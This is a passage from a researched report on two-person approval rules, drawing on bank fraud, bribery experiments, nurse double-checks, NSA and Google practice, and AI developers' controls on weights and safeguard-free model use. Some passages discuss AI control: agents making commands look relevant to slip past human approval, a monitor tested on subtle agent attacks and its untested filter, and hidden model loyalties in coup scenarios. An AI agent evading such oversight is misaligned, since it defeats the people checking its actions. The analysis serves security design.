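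The Bangladesh hackers also attacked the check that follows a transfer. Their malware interfered with the bank's process for documenting confirmations and with its stored record of messages, and other malware then deleted the traces, according to a court filing quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. BBC's *The Lazarus heist* reports that when staff restarted a printer that had stopped working, it printed urgent messages from New York about the orders.

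Other institutions prevented most of the loss, partly by luck. Many of the orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and New York's screening software flagged them for review because "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship under sanctions. Still, $101 million got through. A $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back almost at once, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared into casinos. The Bangladeshi investigation is still unfinished, and in November 2026 the deadline for the investigators' report was extended for the hundredth time, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

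This case applies fairly directly to AI developers, because stolen credentials work the same way whatever they unlock. If the requester and the approver both confirm with a click, an intruder who controls both laptops can give both confirmations. Requiring each person to touch their own physical security key would force the intruder to obtain two objects as well as two passwords.

### Punjab National Bank: approvals that never reached the books

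In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed fraudulent transactions worth about $1.8 billion at a single branch in Mumbai. India's Central Bureau of Investigation accused a deputy manager and a junior colleague of issuing guarantees for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi without the collateral or approvals the bank required. Overseas branches of other Indian banks lent the companies money based on these guarantees.

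The guarantees went out over SWIFT, which at this bank had no link to the main ledger. Staff had to type each one into the ledger separately, and nobody entered these, so an audit of the ledger would have found nothing wrong. SWIFT had separate roles for entering and approving a message, but those protect a bank only while the people who hold them act independently. Investigators alleged that staff here worked together. Laboratory experiments on bribery have tried to measure how readily a second person joins in when there is something to gain.

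The deputy manager had stayed in the same post for about seven years, far too long for such a job. The scheme came to light only after he retired, when the companies asked for new guarantees and his successors demanded collateral. The companies objected that they had never needed any before. If he had taken two weeks' leave while someone else did his job, the same dispute might have arisen years earlier.

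India's central bank said it had warned banks at least three times since August 2016 about possible misuse of SWIFT. It then ordered the banks to connect SWIFT to their ledgers. The AI equivalent would be to compare the approvals the company granted with the sessions the model's servers ran, every day. A session without a matching approval would mean that someone had found a way around the rule. This comparison takes little effort and no judgement about biology, but it works only if the servers record every session. Anthropic's contractors reached Mythos Preview with an access key, and a comparison that covered only sessions from the approved screen would have missed them.

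### What a payment has that a hazardous answer lacks

Thresholds make dual control practical, and they work because every payment has an amount. No comparable number measures the danger of a model's answer. Length is a poor guide, since two lines that correct a failed experiment could help an attacker more than ten pages of textbook virology. A company can sort questions by topic and by which protections are missing, but reasonable people will disagree about the sorting, whereas they can't disagree about which of two payments is larger. Agent runs are easier to grade because they at least have a computing bill and a list of permissions.

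A payment also passes through other institutions, which have their own records and their own reasons to object. In the Bangladesh case, they stopped most of the theft. A model's answer, by contrast, goes straight to the person who asked for it. A classifier might block it, but classifiers may be switched off in a safeguard-free session.

Compulsory leave is also much less effective against misuse of AI models. An embezzler has to keep hiding the theft, but someone who has read a dangerous answer from a model keeps that knowledge while away. Leave would still help expose misuse that needs ongoing attention, such as an AI agent run in secret or a gap in monitoring that one employee keeps open.

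The most important difference is that a bank can limit, and sometimes recover, its losses after a mistake. Citibank could go to court, some banks have insurance, and even a bank that gets nothing back loses no more than it sent. This limit lets a bank release a small payment after a light check and audit it later. An AI company cannot limit the harm from one answer about a pathogen, so for its most hazardous questions it has to put more of its effort into checking before the answer is released.

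## Does a second person prevent wrongdoing and catch mistakes?

Having a second person check before release only helps if that person turns down bad requests. An approver can fail by joining the wrongdoing or by not noticing that anything is wrong. Economists have studied the first failure in bribery games, and hospital researchers have studied the second on wards where two nurses check a medicine. Almost none of this research involved AI developers, so it is better evidence of how pairs fail than of how often they would fail at an AI company.

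### A game in which two officials were more corrupt than one

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the rule on 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player acted as a briber and another as an official, though the instructions used neither word. The briber could send the official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who rejected the money kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it kept the tripled amount and could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses were real money, taken from either payments to other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

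In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials decided together, each with a veto. The pair first answered separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answers and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they did not agree after that, the honest choice stood. Everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Because either official could veto a deal, two officials like those who decided alone would have completed fewer than 25% of the deals if they had chosen independently, and perhaps as few as 6% (0.25 × 0.25).

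Most of the honest officials gave up their veto. When two officials disagreed at first, the corrupt deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Only about 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others, while more than half discussed how to get the most out of the briber over the remaining rounds.

Schikora's figures also give some reason to record an approver's answer before the requester can argue with him. Both officials favoured the deal from the start in 24% of rounds with full bribes and 22% of rounds with split ones. If a first refusal had been final, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one, or slightly less. All of the increase in corruption with two officials came after they learned that they disagreed, though participants might have answered differently had they known their first answer was final. A requester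 who thinks the approver misunderstood her could appeal to a third person, who would see his reasons as well as hers.

### Shared gains and shared responsibility

Pairing people does not always make them more corrupt. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, so two people decided together whether to offer a bribe. The second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds. This may differ from Schikora's result because a briber risks his own money and may get nothing for it, so a cautious partner has a selfish argument against bribing as well as a moral one.

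An approver resembles Schikora's second official more than a second briber, because the request reaches him from someone else and he only has to say yes. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) isolated the effect of that arrangement. In one version of its game, a citizen could offer an official a bribe. If the official accepted, both gained 20 units and a third person lost 40. In another version, the official could cause the same gains and losses alone. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption when the citizen had to take part.

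Verbel attributed the difference to shared responsibility. The same could happen with a questionable request to use a model without safeguards. The requester can tell herself that a colleague approved it, and the approver can tell himself that she is the expert and it was her idea.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 34 manuscripts and 10,923 participants who could earn money by lying in groups. In the most common task, one player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, then does the same with another die. If the reported numbers match, both earn money, and higher numbers pay more. This resembles a request and an approval, because the second player decides whether the first player's report earns money.

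Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but second players reported a match 52% of the time. Pairs reported double sixes, the most profitable result, ten times as often as expected by chance. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed to match every time, compared with 26% when the first player did not. Leib and colleagues concluded that dishonesty spreads between partners, although greed may explain part of the gap, since matching a six pays best. Both players also lied more as the rounds went on.

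These averages are rough because the studies varied enormously. In criticising an earlier analysis of dishonesty research, the blog Data Colada has argued that even simple coin-flipping experiments differ too much to combine meaningfully. Comparisons within a single task, such as the one between partners of brazen and less brazen liars, are more reliable than an average across 21 tasks.

### From students to vetted staff

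The participants in these games knew that nobody would dismiss or prosecute them. Schikora's participants earned €14.37 on average, and the tasks that Leib and colleagues analysed never punished lying. But an employee who helps a colleague extract instructions for a pathogen risks prison. The harm would also be much greater, and groups in the pooled experiments were less dishonest when their lies hurt someone other than the experimenter. They scored about 17 percentage points lower on a scale from 0% for honest reports to 100% for the most profitable lies.

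Results also varied by setting, with groups averaging 47% on that scale in laboratory experiments and 13% in experiments outside the laboratory. In one experiment, researchers sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules, then paired them with others of the same kind. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%. This is some evidence that choosing approvers carefully would help, if a company's vetting can identify rule-followers.

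The most important difference is that the second official in Schikora's game received a bribe, while an approver normally gains nothing when a colleague misuses a model. The games are therefore a poor guide to how many employees would knowingly help with a weapon, but a better guide to smaller lapses that benefit both people. Suppose the requester and the approver both need a safety test finished before a product launch, and the requester asks for wider access than the test requires. Granting it would save them both a day, and any harm would fall on someone else. Schikora's honest officials gave way in a situation close to this one.

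Surveys of workplace fraud show that collusion happens, but they don't show that two-person rules fail. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) cites two such surveys. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2020 survey, 51% of frauds involved more than one person, and KPMG found in 2016 that 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded. If two-person rules stopped every lone thief, all of the remaining frauds would involve collusion. The surveys also count only fraudsters who were caught.

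### How hard it is to find an accomplice

In the earlier example, a requester who could choose among 500 colleagues had a 39% chance that at least one would collude. A company with only 50 possible approvers faces the same risk if each has a 1% chance of being willing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), because the risk depends mainly on the expected number of willing colleagues, which is 0.5 in both cases. If the approver is assigned at random from the 50, the chance that they would collude is only 1%.

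Both figures rest on the assumptions that willingness is a fixed trait and that one colleague's willingness is unrelated to another's. Accomplices may instead cluster in the same team or circle of friends, where a requester would look first. Schikora's pairs also suggest that people who start out unwilling can change their minds.

The 39% assumes, too, that the requester can find the accomplice without anyone reporting her. Suppose that she approaches colleagues one at a time in random order, and stops when one agrees or one reports her. If each colleague agrees with probability c and reports her with probability r, the chance that she finds an accomplice among n colleagues before anyone reports her is

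c/(c + r) × [1 − (1 − c − r)ⁿ]

With c = 1% and n = 50, this gives:

| Chance that a colleague reports the approach | Chance of finding an accomplice first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

If half of the staff would report a colleague who proposed wrongdoing, letting requesters choose their approver is only slightly more dangerous than assigning one at random. But people rarely begin with a proposal that could be reported. They can start with a joke or a minor favour and watch the reaction. Leib suggested in *Scientific American* forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing when they come forward. A colleague who had already done the minor favour could then report the larger request without being punished for the favour.

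A requester who finds a possible accomplice still has to trust him. Andrighetto and colleagues studied this problem with a game in which players could cheat the experimenter together but could also cheat each other. Players managed to collaborate when everyone could see everyone else's past behaviour, but they often betrayed their partners when they had less information. Players who had lied more in earlier solo tasks were also less trustworthy as partners in cheating. Two people who have approved each other's requests for years have had time to learn whether the other bends rules. Random assignment therefore has a second advantage, because it often pairs people who don't know each other well enough to risk colluding.

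Random assignment also needs protection against repeated attempts. If the requester could withdraw and resubmit her request whenever she disliked the approver she was assigned, ten draws would raise her chance of reaching an accomplice from 1% to about 10%. The software could prevent this by sending a resubmitted request to the same approver.

When approvers are assigned at random, collusion is a smaller risk than honest approvers failing to notice a malicious request. If 1% of approvers would collude and the honest ones fall for a well-written pretext 20% of the time, a malicious request gets through with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 21%. Removing every potential colluder would only reduce this to 20%.

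### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide the largest body of research on whether a second person notices an error, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them randomised, and found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than checking by one nurse.

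Where researchers did find a benefit, it was small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one checker to 2.12 with two. This is a 29% reduction, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 double checks. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

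Whether a second nurse catches a mistake depends largely on how she checks. Suppose a nurse calculates that a child needs 2.4 millilitres of a drug. In what researchers call a primed check, she holds up the syringe and asks a colleague, "2.4, right?", so the colleague only has to agree. In an independent check, the colleague reads the prescription and does the calculation herself before comparing results. If the first nurse has misplaced a decimal point, a colleague who does her own calculation will probably notice, but one who hears "2.4" first may find it plausible.

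In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. The nurses almost always did the double checks their hospital required, but the checks were rarely independent. Primed checks, in which one nurse gives the other information that could influence the check, did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

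Westbrook and colleagues observed too few independent checks to show that such checks fail. They did find that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Nurses may have asked for help when a dose looked odd, which would direct the second person's attention to where it was most useful. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

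Some evidence is more favourable to the required checks. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when two people had checked the medicine. But it compared only errors that had happened, so it can't show how many the checks prevented.

A dose is also easier to check than most AI research, because two people can calculate the correct value separately. An approver has no formula for how much virology a safety test needs. If trained nurses get little from a primed check of a number, an approver will probably get even less from a primed check of a research purpose. Some choices do have a definite right answer, such as which model to pick from a menu or which permissions a task needs, and checking those for mistakes is more like checking a dose.

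### When both people miss the same thing

The difference between a primed and an independent check can be put into a formula. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a fraction m of errors. The chance that both miss the same error is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It equals 0 if one person missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second adds the misses they share.

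If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), so the second person still helps, but much less. She then misses 60% of the errors that got past her colleague (12% out of 20%), which are the only errors she was needed to catch. In Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, the correlation was close to 1 because three people misunderstood the software in the same way.

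A less skilled checker can be the better choice if their misses are less correlated with the first person's. Suppose the first person misses 20% of errors. A close teammate also misses 20%, with ρ = 0.5, while someone from another team misses half, but independently of the first person. Then 12% of errors get past both people if the teammate checks, compared with 10% (0.2 × 0.5) if the outsider does. The outsider still has to know enough to catch half of the errors, and most people don't know enough virology to do that.

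If two people each become a little careless because the other is there, they can end up catching barely more errors than one careful person. Suppose their miss rates rise from 20% to 30%. With ρ = 0.5, the formula implies that 19.5% of errors get past both of them, compared with 20% for one careful person working alone. Sagan's warning about guards who rely on each other therefore applies even to a single pair, if they also tend to make the same mistakes.

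### Why approvers stop looking

Rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them, is often a reasonable response to the conditions of the job. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken the second check. Nurses were short of time, colleagues interrupted them, or no second nurse was free. Many thought the risk was too low to justify the effort. According to earlier research summarised in the review, each nurse may also leave the careful work to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared.

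Repetition makes second checks even less reliable. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing children's wards, described a two-signature rule as "performative at best". One nurse said of a dose that had not changed over her last three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was almost certainly correct, but a nurse who reasoned this way would miss the change if someone altered the prescription on Thursday.

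Staff can also be fairly good at finding errors and still skip most of a double check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* tested hospital staff in a simulation with planted hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double check. Just 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

The closest evidence from an AI company concerns staff who approve the actions of AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually waits for the user's approval before running a command that the user has not already allowed. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this review appeared weak, even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. The company thought this was probably because users become less cautious when the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious.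 Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

The user had given the agent its task and was the only human involved, so this was not a two-person rule. Commands also arrive far more often than requests for a safeguard-free model would. But the step was an engineered control, and it could guarantee only that someone clicked, not that anyone had read the command.

An approver at an AI company would also see almost nothing but harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious and he handles 20 each working day. He will see a malicious one about every two years. If he approves everything unread, he will be right 99.99% of the time, and his daily work will give him no sign that he has stopped paying attention. His manager can't tell from the approval rate either, because a careful approver would also approve nearly everything.

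A company could measure how often an approver misses bad requests by planting fake ones among the real requests. If he missed 20 of 100 planted requests, his true miss rate would probably be between about 12% and 28%. The tests would also give him a reason to keep reading, since he would see one every two or three days if one request in 50 were a test. They would have to look like plausible requests from real colleagues, and staff might resent them because checks that feel like distrust can reduce motivation.

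In one trial, Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks by an AI agent, and the monitor caught 91% of them. The company gave no comparable figure for staff who approve commands. The monitor flags about 10,000 items a week, other models filter and summarise them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This makes the researcher's job less repetitive, and a person who reads 20 suspicious transcripts is more likely to stay alert than one who reads thousands of ordinary ones. However, the researcher may never see a real attack if the filter discards it, and Anthropic had not tested the filter as it had tested the monitor.

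### When an approver adds protection

Adding an approver can change how many bad requests people make as well as how many get through. Let h be the share of requests that would be harmful without the rule, k the share that are harmful with it, and a the chance that the approver lets a harmful one through. The rule reduces harm if

k × a < h

If the approver lets through 21% of malicious requests, as in the earlier example, the rule helps unless harmful requests become almost five times as common. But if rubber-stamping raises that share to 95%, the rule does net harm once harmful requests become just over 5% more common. An increase that small could easily happen if requesters check their own work less carefully because someone else will look at it.

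The rule can also make harmful requests less common. Some people drop a request that they would have to justify, and a small chance of getting caught may be enough to deter others. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch noted that in an earlier version of their bribery game, a 0.3% chance of detection significantly reduced corruption, although the penalty was exclusion from the experiment. This deterrence is hard to measure because the deterred requests are never made.

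The approver's own miss rate is easier to change. When the biologist asks for a model without safeguards to test its knowledge of pathogens, the software could pick an approver from another team who understands the subject, does not share her deadline and does not report to her. Before seeing her request, he would read the study plan her project filed earlier and write down which model, topics and session length the work seems to need. The software would then show him her request and record his first answer.

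If the requester picked the wrong model from the menu, the approver's list will name a different one. An invented pretext also has to match a plan that other people have read, and the requester can't privately persuade the approver to reverse a refusal. As with any prior approval, the requester could still ask the model about something else once the session is open.

This kind of check takes far longer than clicking a button. An approver might do it properly for two requests a day, but with 50 he would probably start copying his list from the request, and the check would again be primed rather than independent. A company that wants the protection therefore has to require approval for only a few actions.

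## What do software companies and AI developers already require two people for?

Software engineers do most of their work alone, but many companies want a second person involved when someone changes important code or accesses the live systems that hold customers' data. For live systems, they usually use multi-party authorization, in which software blocks a sensitive command until another authorised user approves it.

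### How a request moves through the system

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), written by Google engineers, gives one of the fullest accounts of two-person rules. Suppose a Google engineer needs to delete 40 corrupted records from a live database. She has no standing permission, so she sends the command to an intermediary program, which holds it.

The program prompts her for a reason. People would type "maintenance" into an empty text box, so Adkins and colleagues suggested structured reasons, such as a bug report number. Software can then check that the report exists and that she is working on it.

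The request goes to an eligible approver other than the requester, usually a colleague who knows the system. The approver needs to see the exact command and what it will affect, and that information may not fit on a phone screen. Adkins and colleagues preferred narrow approvals to broad ones. An approver knows what "delete these 40 records" will do, but approving "administrator rights for the afternoon" mostly means trusting the requester.

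If the approver agrees, the requester gets permission for a limited time, so a thief who takes over the requester's account a week later can't use it. The system logs the request, the reason, the approval and the action, ideally where neither person can alter the record.

Emergency access, which engineers call "breakglass", bypasses the approval. Google advises restricting it to the few people who keep services running, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly so that it works during a real failure.

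Adkins and colleagues also described two weaknesses. If every employee has the same kind of laptop, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the approver's too, so they recommended approving the riskiest requests from a different kind of device. An engineer may also feel unable to refuse a manager standing at his desk. They suggested independently auditing a share of approvals, and warned that the system has little value if people can't say no.

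An AI developer could copy almost all of this for models without safeguards. Narrow approval would be the hardest part to copy, because a research session is open-ended, more like having administrator rights for an afternoon than like deleting 40 records.

### A second engineer for every code change

Code review is a much more common two-person rule. When an engineer proposes a change, it joins the shared code only after a colleague has read the altered lines and approved them. Google enforces this partly through a check in Borg, the system that runs programs in its data centres. As *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains, the check can stop a program from running if its code has not gone through the required review.

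Industry standards treat requiring a second person as an advanced measure. SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, originally required two-person review only at its highest level. The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, offers "dual authorization" for privileged commands, system changes and the deletion of audit records, but leaves all three out of its standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and cautions against dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response.

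Anthropic reported in April 2026 that people review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure before it joins shared codebases, but only some research code. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company requires additional reviews of some changes to its most sensitive repositories and assigns critical parts of the code to designated teams. Claude helps review routine changes.

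AI-written code makes it harder to say who the two people are. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it herself, she is the only person who has seen it. A company that wants two people involved has to count her as the author, even though she wrote none of the code, and have someone else review it.

Code is easier to check than a conversation with a model because the reviewer can read all of it before it runs. If they miss something, the company can often reverse the change.

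### The NSA after Snowden

The best-known attempt to impose a two-person rule on computer staff followed Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had used a system administrator's privileges to copy classified files. Within weeks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. The rule would require two people to be present for sensitive work, such as entering server rooms or copying data onto removable drives. That August, Alexander said the agency would also cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, mostly by automating their work.

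Audits suggest that the NSA found the rule hard to carry out. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, but did not consistently lock the server racks inside and had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general reported that two-person controls were still not properly implemented in data centres and equipment rooms. If an employer as security-conscious as the NSA had not properly implemented the rule after more than four years, an AI company should not assume that announcing one is enough.

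No public evidence shows whether the rule has stopped a theft. It might have hindered Snowden, though perhaps not if it had required only two logins. In a February 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a civilian colleague had typed his own password at Snowden's terminal and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

### Anthropic's second approver

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called for two-party control over the systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

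The rule Anthropic has since described in detail is mainly about model weights. Its public log of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to use multi-party authorization and compulsory code review to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. By May 2025, Anthropic had a procedure close to Google's. An employee who needed the weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission then timed out automatically.

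In February 2026 Anthropic described the rule as covering "model weights and other sensitive resources". It did not list the other resources, and it redacted part of the description for public safety, so outsiders can't tell whether they include sessions with a safeguard-free model. The August 2026 report still listed two-party approval among ten controls on weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which.

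Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop "sophisticated insiders," whom it leaves out of scope. The term covers both staff who always have access to the machines that handle the weights and staff who can only request temporary access. The definition depends entirely on access, so it includes employees with no skill at deception. Anthropic therefore does not claim to be protected against anyone who can use the two-person procedure.

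Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion the same month it activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.

A second approver still offers some protection against a dishonest researcher, who would have to deceive or recruit someone. But Anthropic claimed only that the rule made the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. That claim is about stolen accounts, against which a second approver is most dependable. In February 2026 the company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

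An approval procedure also doesn't restrict people who already have access. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of staff and automated accounts that can reach weights or customer data at any time. It did not say how many remained. Automated accounts are harder to put under a two-person rule, because a program that runs all night can't wait for a colleague to approve each step. A second person could instead approve the program's code and permissions before it starts.

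### What other developers have published

OpenAI also describes a two-person provision for weights in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), its account of how it secures its research supercomputers. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights requires multi-party approval, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit (2025) mentions insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights without explaining them, and refers to the 2024 account.

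The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, came close to an explicit two-person rule. One of its security levels would have barred people outside the core research team from "unilateral access" to weights, with exceptions for business need. This implies that a second person would have to be involved. Later versions replaced these measures with levels borrowed from RAND, which set a security goal but don't specify how to meet it. Google may well apply its company-wide approval system to the weights of its Gemini models, but the newer framework does not commit it to doing so.

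METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects what twelve developers have written. The excerpts on weight security from these five restrict who has access without naming a second approver:

| Developer | Main restriction on access in the excerpt |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 for models that help with biological weapons, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research |
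| Meta | A core research team for high-risk models, a small number of experts for critical-risk ones |
| Microsoft | Core research, safety and security teams for the weights of the most capable models |
| Cohere | Access by role and only when needed, with tighter limits on unreleased weights |
| Magic | Strong access controls and authentication |

Cohere's "just-in-time" access suggests that each request needs approval, but the approval could come from software applying a fixed rule. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a goal of stopping a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it did not mention a second approver as a way to do this.

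Some companies may require a second person without disclosing it, since they have good reasons not to publish every security measure. But outsiders can't hold a company to a rule it hasn't published, and its employees can't point to a public promise when a manager asks them to skip a step.

### Guarding weights does not guard use

None of these provisions requires a second person to approve what an employee asks a model. A researcher normally uses a model through a chat window or with an access key for her programs. A server runs her question through the weights and sends back text, so she can use the model's full capabilities without permission to open the file that contains the weights.

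The contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an improperly obtained key did not access any model weights, so a rule requiring a second person to approve weight access would not have applied to them.

Other protections for weights have the same gap. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive computing environments, which protects the weights because they are several terabytes in size. At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes would take 23 days, and someone would probably notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone from taking a model's answers, since a 10,000-word answer is about 60 kilobytes and would take less than a tenth of a second.

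The NSA's rule had a similar limit. It applied to administrators who moved large amounts of data, but not to people who could open and print a single document. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor working for the agency, printed one classified report, took it out of the building and mailed it to a news organisation.

Weights still deserve stronger protection for one reason: a company can end an employee's session and read the transcript, but it can't do either when a thief runs the model elsewhere. These controls help only if the company notices the misuse in time, however, and one answer may be enough for someone who already has most of the necessary skills.

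### Proposals that would reach use

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed access tiers that would apply directly to the use of models, along with a technical team and an oversight board to govern internal deployment. If the board decides who enters a tier, someone other than the requester would approve her entry, but not each later session.

RAND's security levels do much less to control how models are used. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels according to the attacker each should withstand. Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations. The priorities in the report's summary include keeping weights on fewer systems, authorising fewer people, and running an insider-threat programme. These priorities are meant to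 prevent theft, and they don't include requiring a second approver. A company could meet the goal of a high level and still let one researcher query a model without safeguards, unsupervised.

Forethought, a research organisation, was concerned instead that a company's leaders might use its AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties in models, and security that prevents unauthorised access to models without guardrails. They also recommended that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group had exclusive access. The summary recommendations do not specify that a second person must authorise access. This matters in their scenario because a rule against unauthorised access would not stop a chief executive who can authorise himself.

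Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the most demanding standard on insider threats. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and "controls and/or monitoring" that stop staff, including the CEO, from getting around it.

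A second approver would be one such control, but the policy does not mention it, and its "and/or" wording would let a company rely on monitoring alone. The recommendation also applies only once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A biologist could misuse a model without safeguards long before then.

Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to do it if competitors don't. Its own plan for the same stage is an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and models. Logging would cover far more activity than human approvers could, and it might reveal gradual misuse in which each request looks harmless. But the system would review actions only after they were taken. If the company later wanted to require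 prior approval for a few actions, the logs would help it choose which ones.

### No law appears to require a second approver

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a second person to approve an AI developer's internal use of its models or its employees' access to model weights.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and METR (2025) drew on it for an example company framework. The example calls for encrypted weights, measures against insider threats and limits on "unmonitored" internal access to weights. A developer could meet the last of these by recording what one person does alone.

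The European Union's AI Act includes a two-person rule to protect people from being misidentified by remote biometric systems, which can identify someone from a camera image, for example. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it independently of each other, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not restrict staff at the company that built the system.

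California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. The law lets each company choose its measures. Anthropic's published framework covers how it protects weights.

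SB 53 could still make a voluntary two-person rule binding, because a developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, as METR quotes the statute. If a company wrote in its framework that no employee may open a session without safeguards unless a second person approves, ignoring that rule could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty would give employees a strong reason to refuse an executive who wanted an exception, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to replace "a second employee must approve" with the vaguer "we maintain appropriate access controls".

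## Should a second person approve hazardous questions put to a model without safeguards?

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens offer the closest precedent for a rule on hazardous questions, because their risky work is also open-ended research that only specialists understand. Their experience and two failures at Anthropic suggest that a second person should approve the research plan and any decision to switch off filters, rather than each question.

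### What pathogen laboratories decided

In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. In August 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, as the person responsible. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. That evidence included the time he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. A two-person rule would have prevented him from being there alone.

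The Army treated the problem mainly as one of personnel reliability. In July 2008, days before the announcement about Ivins, it issued a regulation on "biological surety" that borrowed from the military's screening of people who handle nuclear and chemical weapons. Policymakers then had to decide whether university and civilian laboratories should adopt similar screening, and whether they should also forbid anyone to work alone.

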